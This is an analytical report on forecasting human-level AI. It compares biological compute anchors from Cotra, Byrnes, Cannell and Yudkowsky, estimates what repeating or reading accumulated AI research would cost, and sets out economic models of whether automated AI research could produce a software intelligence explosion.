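| Genome | The model runs at the same speed, but developers have to tune only as many numbers as the genome has bytes | 10^33 | 10% |
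| Evolution | Training takes what all nervous systems have done since the first neurons | 10^41 | 10% |

The remaining 10% covers the chance that even the evolution figure is too low.

For the lifetime anchor, Cotra multiplied 10^15 FLOP per second by 10^9 seconds and got 10^24 FLOP, inside Cannell's range. She then raised her estimate about a thousandfold, because GPT-3, the leading language model of 2020, had been trained on as much text as a person could read in a hundred lifetimes, and because babies may be born with a feel for faces, objects and language that a network has to learn. Further adjustments took the median to about 10^28 FLOP. She remained sceptical of this anchor because it implied a fair chance that some company could already have trained a transformative model for between $30 million and $1 billion, and no company had. The absence of such a model is good evidence about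 what people knew how to build in 2020, but weak evidence about what a better-informed developer could have built with the same money.

The genome anchor is based on the size of the human genome, which holds only about 750 million bytes. Evolution therefore searched only among brains that a genome of that size can specify, a far smaller space than that of all possible brains. Suppose a developer could do the same, needed about one trial per byte, and had to run each trial for five years of the model's experience to see whether it worked. The total would be 10^16 FLOP per second × 1.6 × 10^8 seconds × 7.5 × 10^8 trials, or about 10^33 FLOP. Cotra tested this reasoning on mice, whose genome is about the same size. It implied that a network able to learn new video games within about an hour should have cost about $2 million to train, but nobody had managed to train one.

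Worms account for most of the compute in the evolution anchor. Cotra assumed that the average ancestor had a nervous system like a nematode's, performing 10^4 FLOP per second, and that 10^21 such animals were alive at any time. Over the 10^16 seconds since the first neurons, that gives 10^41 FLOP. She saw ways to use less compute, since natural population sizes were not set to save computation and survival is a noisy test of intelligence. But the figure counts only nervous systems, and rerunning evolution would also require simulating the animals' environment.

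The unadjusted compute estimates for one lifetime and for all of evolution differ by 17 orders of magnitude, and little of that difference comes from uncertainty about neurons. The lifetime estimate assumes that the developer starts with a design as good as a newborn's brain, while the evolution estimate assumes that the developer starts with no design. The difference is therefore a rough measure of how much compute a developer would save by knowing how to build a brain.

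### A mind on a gaming PC

In *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023), Steven Byrnes, a researcher who studies brain-like AI, first estimated the compute needed to run a human-level AI, rather than to train it. He gave a 75% chance that one gaming PC from January 2023 would be enough once people had known how to build such an AI for about three years. By human level he meant the ability to do science like the mathematician John von Neumann, at human speed.

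He started from published estimates of synapse counts and firing rates, preferred the lower ones, and got 10^13 to 10^14 signals per second. He allowed one FLOP per signal, which comes to at most 10^14 FLOP per second. The graphics card he had in mind, Nvidia's RTX 4090, delivers 8.3 × 10^13.

Byrnes thought even this estimate was too high, because it counts the compute needed to imitate neurons. A laptop does thousands of times more work to simulate every transistor of a pocket calculator multiplying two numbers than to multiply them directly. Similarly, a programmer who understood the brain's learning algorithm could write it directly for the chip and might need 100 times less compute, though Byrnes didn't show how he derived that number.

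Memory is the weaker part of Byrnes's case. He guessed that a tenth of the cortex holds roughly the kind of knowledge a language model holds, and from that estimated that the brain stores 10 gigabytes or less of learned information. The card in his argument, which has 16 gigabytes of memory, could read all of that a hundred times a second. In 2024 he conceded that people with extraordinary memories, such as Kim Peek, who reportedly knew thousands of books almost word for word, cast doubt on this figure. He now prefers a limit of 100 gigabytes. That much would not fit in the card's memory, but he has kept his main probability estimate.

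Cannell, who read a draft, objected that compressed memories take extra computation to use. He has argued elsewhere that training a human-level AI would take about a thousand GPUs, mainly for their memory. Forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus were even further from Byrnes's estimate, with a median for human-level AI of 3 × 10^17 FLOP per second, over three thousand times his figure.

Byrnes also noted that an engineer's brain does only 20 times as much computation by age 20 as it does in one year of work. For AI, an extrapolation from language models had put the ratio of training compute to compute for a year of work at several hundred million. He had no good explanation for the difference. If AI could learn as people do, training would take little compute as well. At 10^14 FLOP per second, twenty years comes to about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which a thousand gaming cards could supply in nine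 days if the learning could run in parallel. Byrnes's main worry about his own estimate was that researchers would miss some principle the brain uses and make up for it with scale.

### Yudkowsky's reply: the requirement keeps falling

In *Biology-Inspired AGI Timelines*, an imaginary dialogue with Moravec and his successors, Yudkowsky rejected the whole method. He argued that the arrival of human-level AI depends on how much hardware exists, how much people know about building minds, and how much hardware each level of knowledge requires. The amount of hardware is easy to plot, but nobody has a good measure of the knowledge, and the hardware required at each level is almost unknown. We can say only that this requirement falls over time as knowledge accumulates.

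He compared the anchors to an argument based on power consumption. A brain runs on about 20 watts, but nobody thinks human-level AI became possible when computers could first draw 20 watts. Machines use energy very differently from brains, and he saw no reason to expect them to use computation similarly.

For readers who insisted on using biology, Yudkowsky suggested treating the anchors as two ends of a scale. Researchers in 1960, given an unlimited computer, might have had no faster way to build AI than to run a vast evolutionary competition among programs, which would take about 10^43 operations. By 2020 they had gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a network's weights in the direction that reduces its errors. He estimated that this lowered the requirement by about ten orders of magnitude, and he expected further discoveries to push it towards the compute needed to run a single brain.

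Whether extra compute helps also depends on research knowledge. The winning entry in a 2007 stage of the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, averaged 107 models. A modern developer would train one larger network instead, but at the time wider networks helped little and deeper ones did not work.

Cotra had allowed for this kind of progress by assuming that the compute required would halve every two to three years. Yudkowsky doubted that a steady rate of halving could represent such progress. He argued that this assumption implied a programmer limited to the methods of 2006 could have matched AlphaGo, the program that beat a Go champion in 2016, using only 8 to 16 times as much compute.

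In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), the writer Scott Alexander checked Cotra's forecast against events. Cotra came close on spending and the price of chips, but she expected methods to improve by about 30% a year, and the later estimate he relies on is 200%, a threefold gain. Using the newer figures for compute and methods moved the date in an updated version of her model from 2043 to about 2030. Her forecast missed mainly because she underestimated how fast knowledge would grow, which supports Yudkowsky. The result also supports Cotra, because the improvement was steady enough to express as a yearly multiplier.

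Yudkowsky was less accurate about how far GPT would scale. When he was asked whether the anchors gave at least a soft upper limit, he answered that this assumed the method would work at all, and he suspected that a scaled-up GPT would level off at about the ability of GPT-4. Models have since gone far beyond that. Developers did add something new by training models to reason at length before they answer, but Alexander does not count this as the kind of upheaval Yudkowsky predicted.

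### Whether the best design is already known

Cannell's strongest argument against the compute requirement falling much further is that the search for more efficient designs may be nearly over. Natural selection tested nervous systems for hundreds of millions of years and reached similar solutions in distant lineages. Human researchers then arrived at the same general solution, a large neural network that learns a model of the world from experience. A design thousands of times more efficient would have to be one that both evolution and researchers had missed. He pointed out that programmers have usually reached the limits of a new games console within a few years, and that no clever programming could make an Atari run a modern game engine.

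The record since 2020 fits Cannell's claim about the general design, because leading models are still neural networks trained by gradient descent. It fits his conclusion about efficiency less well. A threefold gain every year compounds to about 240-fold over five years, and developers found those savings without changing the general design. Cannell said he had seen room for "a few OOM" (orders of magnitude) of improvement in places, though he thought reaching human-level AI would require much of it. He argues against a sudden leap, and there has been none so far, but many modest gains can add up to as much over a few years.

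The agreement between evolution and engineers is also weaker evidence than it looks. Natural selection had to build brains from slow, noisy cells, with limited food, for animals that didn't need calculus. Yudkowsky argued that a chip able to do a billion steps in sequence each second should allow methods that need less compute than those available to neurons, which are limited to a hundred or so. Cannell answered that efficient chips are parallel too, and that the successful AI systems are broad, shallow networks much like the brain. That describes the systems people have built so far, but they might build different ones with more knowledge. A single skill can also need a far smaller network than a brain. Byrnes notes that a network of fewer than 50 million parameters plays chess at a superhuman level, while a honeybee has perhaps a billion synapses. Nobody knows whether research is more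 like chess in this respect or more like the everyday tasks the brain evolved for.

### The estimates beside the models of 2026

All of these works forecast human-level AI, and there are now models to compare with their forecasts. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) reports Anthropic's statement that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took no more than 10^26 FLOP to train, and many took considerably less. A reply there adds that the largest may have used more. The largest training run in Epoch AI's records is Grok 4's, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP.

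So models that write most of a leading laboratory's code took roughly as much compute as the top of Cannell's range. Whether they count as human-level depends on the work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's office, and none met the standard expected of an employee.

Cotra's figures assume the methods of 2020. If methods have improved threefold a year since then, 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 7 × 10^28 FLOP in 2020. That is close to her lifetime anchor, the one she trusted least, and about a thousandth of the lowest neural network anchor. Current models have not transformed the world economy, so the higher anchors may still prove right about the compute needed to do that. But much skilled work has turned out to need far less compute than most of her estimates implied.

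GPT-4's training compute is similar to the compute a human brain uses during an upbringing, but this is partly a coincidence. Cannell estimated that GPT-4 was about a hundred times smaller than a brain and trained on perhaps a thousand lifetimes' worth of reading, so the differences in size and data roughly offset each other. A method that learned as much from each page as a person does could change how much compute is needed.

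For that reason, biology gives an upper bound on the compute needed but no lower bound. If a brain can learn a profession with the equivalent of 10^24 to 10^26 FLOP, then so can a machine whose designers understand brains well enough, and many data centres can already supply that much. Biology doesn't show how much less would be enough, or how soon anyone will find out. The estimates based on a single lifetime also cover only the final, successful training run. Only the evolution anchor includes the failed attempts, and it is so large partly because natural selection works without any record of them.

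## How large the accumulated research is, and what repeating or reading it would cost

Unlike natural selection, AI researchers record their work, or at least the part that succeeds. An AI could read that record or work everything out again. Nobody would choose to repeat decades of research, but estimating what that would take shows how much reading the record saves.

### How much research there is

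Counts of the AI papers published in 2024 range from 12,000 to 258,000. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* (2026) gives the lowest count, which covers five leading conferences. *New report shows China dominates in AI research* (Ellis, 2025) gives 60,000, based on a database run by the research technology company Digital Science. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives the highest count, which was made by using software to identify AI papers among all computer science publications. This count probably includes many papers that apply known techniques to a new problem.

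*The AI research space shapes country academic performance* (2026) collected 496,577 papers published in 41 conferences and 139 journals between 1990 and 2021. Much of the record is recent. Output at the five leading conferences grew tenfold between 2014 and 2024, and a fifth of their papers from that period appeared in 2024. *Topical Phase Transitions in Artificial Intelligence Research* (2026), which covers a slightly different set of five conferences, found that output grew from about 2,445 papers in 2017 to 19,800 in 2025.

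Counts of AI researchers vary just as widely because they use different definitions of who qualifies. *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) counted authors in one collection of papers. *Measurement in AI Policy* (2020) includes a count by the Canadian company Element AI of everyone who had published at 21 leading conferences. Stanford HAI used a commercial database of people who have produced research, data sets or models.

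| Year | Group | People | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Authors in one collection of AI papers | 194 | *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* |
| 2018 | Authors at 21 leading conferences | 22,400 | *Measurement in AI Policy* |
| 2019 | Authors in the same collection as for 2000 | nearly 54,000 | *Predicting Star Scientists in the Field of Artificial Intelligence* |
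| 2025 | AI authors and inventors in 21 countries, without China | about 523,000 | Stanford HAI |

The figure for 2000 is far too low. That collection holds only 91 papers from 2000, while Digital Science found almost 10,000. Including China would add a lot to the 2025 figure, since Digital Science counts 30,000 active AI researchers there even under its narrower definition.

Element AI found, judging by citations, that only about 18% of the conference authors it counted, or some 4,000 people, had contributed to work with a major impact. IndustryWeek's *Just How Shallow is the Artificial Intelligence Talent Pool?* reports an earlier estimate by the company of about 5,000 people at the cutting edge, among 22,000 AI researchers with PhDs.

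None of this measures the total labour directly. If each of the half-million papers up to 2021 took one researcher-year, split among its authors, the total would be about 500,000 researcher-years. The example that follows uses a round figure of the same order, 300,000 researcher-years, which is 10,000 researchers working for 30 years. The true number could easily be several times larger or smaller.

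### Repeating the thinking

Suppose a developer runs AI researchers on one million GPUs, about a twentieth of the world's stock at the end of 2025. How long the AI researchers would take to do 300,000 researcher-years of work depends mostly on how many of them fit on a chip, and two reasonable ways of estimating that number differ by a factor of a thousand.

Cannell's *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* estimates that keeping up with a brain takes 10^16 FLOP per second and that a GPU provides 10^15, so each mind needs 10 GPUs. At that rate, the developer's million GPUs could run 100,000 AI researchers, who would match the total accumulated research in three years. Memory could raise the requirement, because Cannell puts the brain's capacity at 10 terabytes and a GPU's at 100 gigabytes. Holding one mind would therefore take 100 GPUs, although ten copies could share them if they also shared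 the same memories.

The other starts from language models. A model performs roughly two operations per active weight to produce each token (a word or piece of a word). With 500 billion active weights, that is 10^12 FLOP per token. Cannell estimates in *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that human thought runs at about 10 tokens per second. A model working at that pace needs 10^13 FLOP per second, so one GPU can run 100 copies. The developer then has 100 million AI researchers, who match the total in about a day.

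The second rate is generous. It assumes a model with five hundred billion weights, and Stanford HAI notes that several leading developers no longer publish the size of their models. GPUs also generate text less efficiently than they train on it, as Cannell points out, so they would run below full speed. Ten tokens a second from a model may also be more or less useful than the same number from a good researcher.

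Both answers also assume that doubling the number of researchers doubles their output, but the increase is usually smaller. Two teams may pursue the same idea without knowing it, people spend time coordinating, and the tenth person to join a project tends to add less than the first. Economists model this by making the yearly output of N researchers working in parallel proportional to N^λ, where λ, the duplication penalty, is at most 1. With λ = 1 there is no penalty, while with λ = 0.5 it takes four times as many researchers to double the output.

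On this assumption, people produced 30 × 10,000^λ units of research in the example. Dividing by the yearly output of the AI fleet gives the time the fleet needs:

time in years = 30 × (10,000 / fleet size)^λ

| λ | 100,000 AI researchers | 100 million AI researchers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 1 day |
| 0.75 | 5.3 years | 11 days |
| 0.5 | 9.5 years | 0.3 years |
| 0.25 | 17 years | 3 years |

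The penalty matters more for the larger fleet. Lowering λ from 1 to 0.5 roughly triples the time for 100,000 researchers and makes it a hundred times longer for 100 million.

Any value of λ for such a fleet is a guess. Element AI's figures in *Measurement in AI Policy* give a crude comparison for people. Between 2015 and 2018, the number of authors at leading conferences rose by 36% and the number of publications by 25%. If publications were a good measure of output, λ would be about 0.7. They are not a very good measure, since a paper can contain anything from a small adjustment to an invention as important as the transformer.

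AI copies might duplicate each other's work more than people do. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell wrote that training is so expensive that digital minds will tend to be "many instances of a few minds", which would presumably have the same ideas and blind spots. Mishka, the reader who objected to his retraining estimate, expected the opposite. Mishka argued that people cannot keep up with all the papers and software in their field, and that the biggest early gain may come from AI researchers' ability to collaborate.

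A developer can also avoid some of the penalty by running fewer copies faster. If the same chips run a tenth as many researchers, each thinking ten times as fast, then with λ = 0.5 the smaller fleet needs 3 years instead of 9.5, and the larger one needs about five weeks instead of 0.3 years. Cannell expects AI to be able to think much faster than people, but only by using enormous resources, so on real hardware a tenfold speedup may require cutting the number of copies by more than a factor of ten.

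The formula leaves out several other factors. An AI that runs around the clock works about four times as many hours a year as a person with a full-time job. A fleet of copies of the field's best researcher would also get more done than the same number of typical researchers. But the serial bottlenecks that Sandberg described would slow the fleet down. The largest omission is experiments, because the example uses all one million GPUs to run the AIs and leaves none to test their results.

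### Repeating the experiments

Repeating past experiments would take a small share of today's compute, because the compute available for experiments has grown so fast. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026) reports that the compute used in the largest training runs has grown about fourfold a year over the past decade. Stanford HAI reports that the world's total AI computing capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year since 2022. Neither figure measures the compute used for experiments, but suppose that it has also grown fourfold a year.

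Last year's experimental compute was 1/4 of this year's, the year before's was 1/16, and so on back to the beginning of the field. These fractions add up to 1/3, so all earlier years together used as much experimental compute as the field now uses in four months. If compute grew 3.3-fold a year instead of fourfold, the figure would be about five months.

Better methods further reduce the compute needed to reach the same results. Genewein and colleagues estimate that effective compute has grown about tenfold a year. At that rate, the effective compute of all earlier years adds up to a ninth of the current year's, or about six weeks' worth.

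The number of researchers has grown much more slowly than compute. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* covers five conferences, which published 3.7 times as many papers in the ten years before 2024 as in 2024 itself. If paper counts are a fair guide to research labour, today's researchers would need nearly four years to redo the thinking of the previous ten, but only a few months to redo the computing. Because past AI research used a lot of labour and very little compute by present standards, an AI fleet that supplies abundant labour is well suited to repeating it.

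A fixed supply of chips is less well suited to extending the accumulated research. By the end of this year, the total compute ever used for experiments will be 1 1/3 times this year's amount. If the supply of chips is frozen, doubling that total will take 16 months, the next doubling will take 32 months, and the one after that will take more than five years. With fourfold annual growth, the total had been doubling about every six months.

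If each new improvement is harder to find than the last, progress depends on how many times the accumulated research doubles. Economic models of research often assume that progress depends on the proportional increase in past research, so going from 100 experiments to 200 brings the same gain as going from 1,000 to 2,000. If better methods let researchers get the same information from half the compute, the 16-month doubling would take 8 months. Whether such savings come quickly enough to offset the increasing time each doubling takes depends on the returns to research.

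### What reading saves

Finding a research result takes more trials than checking it. If a team tries 200 changes to a training method and one of them works, the team has run 200 trials to find it. Someone who reads the team's paper can check that change with a single test, or skip the test if they trust the paper.

Using the same illustrative figures as before, repeating 300,000 years of thinking at 10^13 FLOP per second would take about 10^26 FLOP, as much as a large training run. If each of the half-million papers is 10,000 tokens long, the whole collection has 5 billion tokens, half of what Cannell estimates a person thinks in a lifetime. At 10^12 FLOP per token, reading it would take 5 × 10^21 FLOP, which a million GPUs at full speed could do in five seconds. Reading the papers would therefore take about 20,000 times less compute than repeating the thinking, before counting any of the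 experiments.

Understanding the research takes more than reading every word, but even if the AI thought for a hundred tokens about each token it read, repeating the research would still take almost 200 times as much compute. This calculation assumes that one model reads for all the copies. If 100 million copies each read the whole collection separately, the million GPUs would need 16 years. A developer avoids this by training a model on the papers once and then copying it, so that every copy starts with what the first one learned. Training on a text takes about three times as much compute as reading it, which hardly changes the result.

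A person reading one paper an hour, full time, would need about 250 years to read the half-million papers. In the comments on *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2*, Cannell described human culture as a way around the limits of a single lifetime. Each new mind can learn from "compressed summary experiences" of everyone who came before, so the experience available to it grows with the whole population. A scientific paper is one such summary, and may report in a few pages what took several people a year to find out.

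Checking the research still takes computing time. *The Shift Toward Open and Reproducible AI Research* classed 92% of its 56,800 papers as empirical, and verifying an empirical claim means running the experiment again. This may take minutes for a small model, but for the largest models it can occupy a substantial part of a laboratory's chips. Rebuilding a result from its paper can also be difficult, and researchers now use the task to test AI systems. A sensible reader would check only the results it intended to use.

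### What papers and code leave out

Scientists mostly publish what worked. In the example of the 200 changes, the paper describes one success and perhaps two or three of the failures. This matters little to a reader who wants to use the successful method, but a reader who wants to improve on it may repeat many of the other 196 or so trials because they can't know that those trials already failed.

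Researchers also have tacit knowledge, which they have never written down or could not write down. An experienced engineer may see from the shape of an error curve that a training run is about to go wrong, or sense which small-scale results will hold up at a larger size. People usually acquire this knowledge by working with someone who has it. A reader of *Contra Yudkowsky on Doom from Foom #2* argued that each time a great scientist or engineer dies, a lot of intuition and skill is lost, because language can express only part of it. Cannell agreed about the loss, but thought that people had recorded much of their most important knowledge.

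A developer who copies a model also copies its unwritten skills, which gives software an advantage. The first model still has to acquire those skills. It can learn some from the code, notes and discussions of people who had them, but it probably has to learn the rest through practice, and practising on training runs takes experimental compute.

A third gap exists because companies choose not to publish some of their work. According to Stanford HAI, companies built over 90% of the notable AI models of 2025 but produced only 11.5% of AI publications in 2024. They contributed 19 of the 100 most-cited papers of 2022, but only six of the 100 most-cited papers of 2024. Of the 95 notable models released in 2025, 80 came without their training code, and only four came with fully open code. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have also stopped disclosing the size of some of their largest models, how much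 data they trained them on and how long the training took.

The public record is therefore weakest on how to train the best models, which is what a newcomer most needs to know. An AI working inside a leading company has much better sources, including the company's code, its records of failed runs and its staff's arguments about them. It cannot read the equivalent files at other companies, which may well have used their own compute on the same failures.

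### Source code and learned weights

Yudkowsky's picture of an AI that rewrites its own source code fits a program that people wrote line by line. A neural network's abilities are in its learned weights, which take up far more storage than its code. A million lines of code is about 40 megabytes. A trillion weights, about the largest number that developers have reported in recent years, take up 2 terabytes at two bytes each, or 50,000 times as much.

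A programmer can make a network ten times deeper by changing one number in the code, but the new network can do nothing useful until someone trains it. Cannell wrote in a comment on *Contra Yudkowsky on AI Doom* that the need for massive training compute "largely defeats" the idea of a modest rewrite. The code also does not contain the training data, and the choice of data matters a great deal. Stanford HAI describes an open model, OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, that has nearly 90 times fewer weights than Grok 4 but achieves comparable results on several benchmarks because its data was carefully selected and cleaned.

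But file size is a poor measure of the code's value. According to Genewein and colleagues, gains in algorithmic efficiency have come largely from many small changes that add up, and less from breakthroughs such as the transformer. A leading company's code contains many of these small changes. Each may be only a few lines long, but finding it took many trials that the code doesn't record. So although the code is a tiny fraction of the trained network's size, it is one of the most concentrated forms of accumulated research. Some improvements to the code also need no new training. For example, if an AI writes faster software for running models, its developer can run more copies the same day.

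Trained weights are also a form of accumulated research that new models can learn from. In distillation, developers train one network on the answers of another until it behaves similarly. Cannell describes language models as a partial distillation of human minds, because they learn from what people have written. Developers can transfer abilities this way without knowing how the first network represents them, and doing so usually costs much less than the original training. However, a network trained only on another's answers generally does not become much more capable than the network that produced them.

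### Reaching the frontier and going beyond it

Reading has a similar limit. It can bring an AI up to the frontier of research with a tiny fraction of the resources the research took, but it can't supply results that nobody has found yet. To find those, the AI has to go through the same kind of trial and error as the people whose papers it read.

A well-read searcher can still skip trials that others have reported as failures and make the connections between papers that Yudkowsky expected from a reader of the whole field. Some of these connections may themselves be discoveries. This lowers the cost of going beyond the frontier, but counting papers doesn't show by how much. The knowledge-centred view depends on the reduction being large.

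In mathematics, AI can go beyond what it has read. Genewein and colleagues list several recent results from AI systems, including a proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can break down in finite time when an outside force is added. They say such work is possible today only with a great deal of money and compute. The models had already learned the mathematical literature in training, so most of that compute went to searching for new results.

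The search was still easier than it would be in AI research, because a computer can check a proof without running an experiment. To find out whether a new training method works, someone has to train a model with it. If the developer in the example gave half of the million GPUs to experiments, the other half could still run 50 million AI researchers. Each researcher could use one GPU for about 14 minutes a day to test ideas.

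## Economic models of AI research

Economists have equations for situations where one input is abundant and another is scarce. Since 2023, several groups have adapted these equations to AI research, where researchers could be plentiful while GPUs for their experiments remain scarce. The researchers may themselves be software and benefit from their own discoveries.

### The basic equation

The starting point is a model of innovation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995. Let A stand for the level of AI software, measured so that when A doubles, the same chips do twice as much useful work. Then

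growth rate of A = a × R^λ × A^(−β)

Here R is research effort, a is a constant that depends on the units, and λ is the duplication penalty. The exponent β is positive and measures how quickly ideas get harder to find. If β is 0.5, for example, the same effort improves software half as fast once the software is four times better.

The returns to research, r, are the number of times software doubles when the total research done so far doubles. In this model, r = λ/β. To see why, suppose there is no duplication penalty, so λ = 1. Adding up the growth over time then shows that A^β is proportional to total research. With β = 0.5, doubling total research multiplies A by four, which is two doublings, so r = 2. A duplication penalty reduces λ and lowers r in proportion to it. When software and research effort both grow at steady rates, r also equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth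 rate of research effort. Researchers usually estimate r from this ratio.

If people do the research, a constant number of them will improve software more and more slowly, and steady progress takes a growing workforce. If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, research effort rises with A, because better software lets the same chips do more thinking. Putting A in place of R gives

growth rate of A = constant × A^(λ − β)

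If λ is greater than β, that is, if r is greater than 1, this growth rate rises as A rises, so progress accelerates. If r is below 1, progress slows down, and if r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially. The condition that r is greater than 1 is the simplest one for a software intelligence explosion, and it assumes that only the amount of thinking limits research.

### Acceleration and fizzling

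In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson illustrate the condition with AIs that each write one research paper a month. The example starts with one AI. Its first two papers double the efficiency of its software, so after two months the same chips can run two AIs.

| | Papers needed for each doubling | Months each doubling takes |
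|---|---|---|
| Progress fizzles | 2, 6, 18 | 2, 3, 4.5 |
| Progress accelerates | 2, 3, 4.5 | 2, 1.5, 1.1 |

Ideas get harder to find in both cases. The workforce doubles with each doubling of software, so doublings speed up only if each one needs less than twice as many papers as the last. In the accelerating case, the doubling times add up to eight months, after which software would be infinitely good. Software on a fixed set of chips must have some limit, so the equation can only describe progress well below that limit.

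Software progress that slows over time can still be fast at first. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. If r is 0.7, each doubling takes 35% longer than the one before, but software still improves about 30-fold in ten months. If r is 3, each doubling takes 37% less time than the one before, and the same improvement takes under eleven weeks.

Eth and Davidson took their values of r mostly from Epoch AI, which compared gains in efficiency with growth in research effort in several fields. The central estimates were 0.8 for computer chess, 1.1 for linear programming, 1.4 for image recognition, 1.6 for reinforcement learning and 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Eth and Davidson treated image recognition as the most relevant, although its range ran from 0.8 to 2.4. They raised the estimate to between 1 and 4 to allow for gains the data left out, such as new capabilities. Then they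 lowered it to between 0.5 and 2 because researchers had more compute each year over the period the data covered. The basic equation has no term for the effect of this extra compute, so some of the progress attributed to researchers may have come from it.

### A ceiling on research effort

To add compute, economists usually combine the two inputs with a constant-elasticity formula. With equal weights, it is

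R = [½ L^ρ + ½ C^ρ]^(1/ρ)

L is research labour and C is experimental compute, both measured as multiples of their present amounts. The parameter ρ determines the elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ). If ρ is negative, σ is below 1, and adding labour helps less and less unless compute grows too.

If compute (C) stays at 1 while labour (L) grows without limit, research effort (R) still has a ceiling. With ρ = −0.2, the term L^(−0.2) shrinks to zero, which leaves R = (½)^(−5) = 32. Even an infinite number of researchers could therefore raise research effort only 32-fold. With ρ = −0.4, the ceiling is 2^2.5, or about 5.7.

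| ρ | σ | 1,000 times the labour | 100,000 times the labour | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 32 | 316 | no ceiling |
| −0.1 | 0.91 | 18 | 66 | 1,024 |
| −0.2 | 0.83 | 10 | 20 | 32 |
| −0.4 | 0.71 | 4.9 | 5.5 | 5.7 |
| −1 | 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Forethought's note on compute bottlenecks, also by Davidson, treats these figures as speed-ups of software progress. The duplication penalty in the basic equation would make the speed-ups smaller. If λ is 0.6, a 32-fold increase in effort makes progress only eight times faster.

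If σ is below 1 and the supply of experiments is fixed, research effort has a ceiling. Once effort can no longer rise, ideas keep getting harder to find and growth slows, so progress cannot accelerate indefinitely, however large r is. Whitfill and Wu also list easy substitution between labour and compute as a necessary condition for an intelligence explosion, though their estimates of σ from company data diverge.

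### The comparison with factories

Researchers at Epoch AI raised this objection against a software intelligence explosion. They knew of no good estimate of σ for AI research, so they looked at other parts of the economy. A 2014 study of American manufacturing had estimated σ between labour and capital at 0.7, or a ρ of about −0.4. They concluded that with substitution this weak, an explosion would end before software became even ten times more efficient. Davidson reports that economists' estimates of ρ range from −1.2 to −0.15, which would put the ceiling between about 2 and 100.

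Davidson replies that factories are a poor guide, partly because the studies typically cover cases in which the ratio of labour to capital varied only about twofold, whereas AI could multiply research labour thousands of times. This is a good reason to distrust the ceiling of 5.7, but it doesn't favour a higher ceiling over a lower one.

Estimates over longer periods also tend to show easier substitution, and over the long run economies behave roughly as if σ were 1. Jones has suggested that firms need time to invent ways of working that suit a new mix of labour and capital. Davidson thinks fast AI researchers might reorganise their work in days or weeks. However, they would also have to find out which new ways of working succeed, and that may take experiments.

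Davidson adds that a laboratory needs only one way to make progress with little compute, such as extrapolating from small experiments or improving the software around a model without retraining it. The relevant σ is then the σ of the best available route, provided useful ideas for it don't run out.

He also finds the implied ceilings implausibly low. After discussing with AI researchers what unlimited labour could do, he considers a ceiling below 10 implausible and has weaker doubts about one below 30. He acknowledges that a sceptic could accept a low ceiling, but notes that infinitely many AIs could do an experiment's arithmetic in their heads, so labour can in principle replace compute entirely. This matters little when the stock of chips is fixed, because the AIs' thinking also uses chips, and far less efficiently than running the experiment would.

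Davidson's best guess is that ρ lies between −0.2 and 0. He therefore thinks compute would become a bottleneck only in the later stages of an explosion, though he allows that it could happen much sooner.

### A higher threshold without a ceiling

When σ is exactly 1, the formula takes a simpler form named after the economists Cobb and Douglas:

R = L^s × C^(1 − s)

The exponent s is labour's share, the percentage by which research effort rises when labour rises by 1%. With compute fixed, adding labour can raise effort without limit, but if s = ½, doubling labour raises effort by only 41%. If AI labour grows in proportion to A while compute stays fixed, the growth rate of A is a constant times A^(λs − β). Progress therefore accelerates only if r × s is above 1, where r = λ/β. If labour and compute have equal shares (s = ½), r must exceed 2.

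Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, by Davidson and Tom Houlden, uses this version. Its central values are λ = 0.6, s = 0.5 and β = 0.25, so r is 2.4 and r × s is 1.2.

| Step | Estimate of r × s after it |
|---|---|
| Start from Epoch AI's figure for image recognition | 1.4 |
| Better training also makes AI more capable | 2.8 |
| Include gains made after the main training, such as better prompting | 4 |
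| Compute for experiments stops growing | 3 |
| Researchers can no longer find easy ideas at new scales of hardware | 1.7 |
| Returns fall as software gets closer to its limits | 1.2 |

The first figure comes from data, and the cut to 1.7 uses the ratio of two measured rates of progress. The other steps depend largely on judgement, and the cut from 4 to 3 looks too small to be consistent with the model. If experimental compute had half the weight and had grown as fast as the number of researchers, it would account for half of the past progress. Freezing it would then lower the estimate from 4 to 2, and the remaining steps would lower it to about 0.8, below the threshold. Davidson and Houlden justify the smaller cut by arguing that near-frontier experiments matter most and that their number has not grown.

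They used a wide range of returns, from 0.4 to 3.6, and assumed these would fall to zero once software had improved by another 6 to 16 orders of magnitude. They also assumed full automation would immediately make software progress 2 to 32 times faster. About 60% of their simulations produced at least three years of AI progress, at recent rates, within one year, and about 20% produced at least ten.

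Compute limits the speed of progress only late, as Davidson claims, but the threshold implies that it can stop progress from accelerating much earlier. If σ is below 1, labour's share falls as labour becomes abundant. With ρ = −0.2, the share falls from ½ to ⅕ once labour has grown a thousandfold, so r would then have to exceed 5 for progress to keep accelerating. Research effort would be ten times today's level and progress could be very fast, but for most estimates of r it would already be slowing down.

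### Experiments that get cheaper

These calculations hold the supply of experiments fixed, but better algorithms can let researchers run more experiments on the same chips. Replacing C with C × A^δ accounts for this. The exponent δ is 1 if doubling the level of software halves the compute each useful experiment needs, and 0 if better software doesn't reduce that compute at all.

In the Cobb–Douglas case, progress now accelerates if r × [s + δ(1 − s)] is above 1. For instance, if r is 1.5 and labour's share, s, is ½, progress accelerates when δ is above ⅓. At δ = 1 the condition goes back to r > 1, as if compute did not matter.

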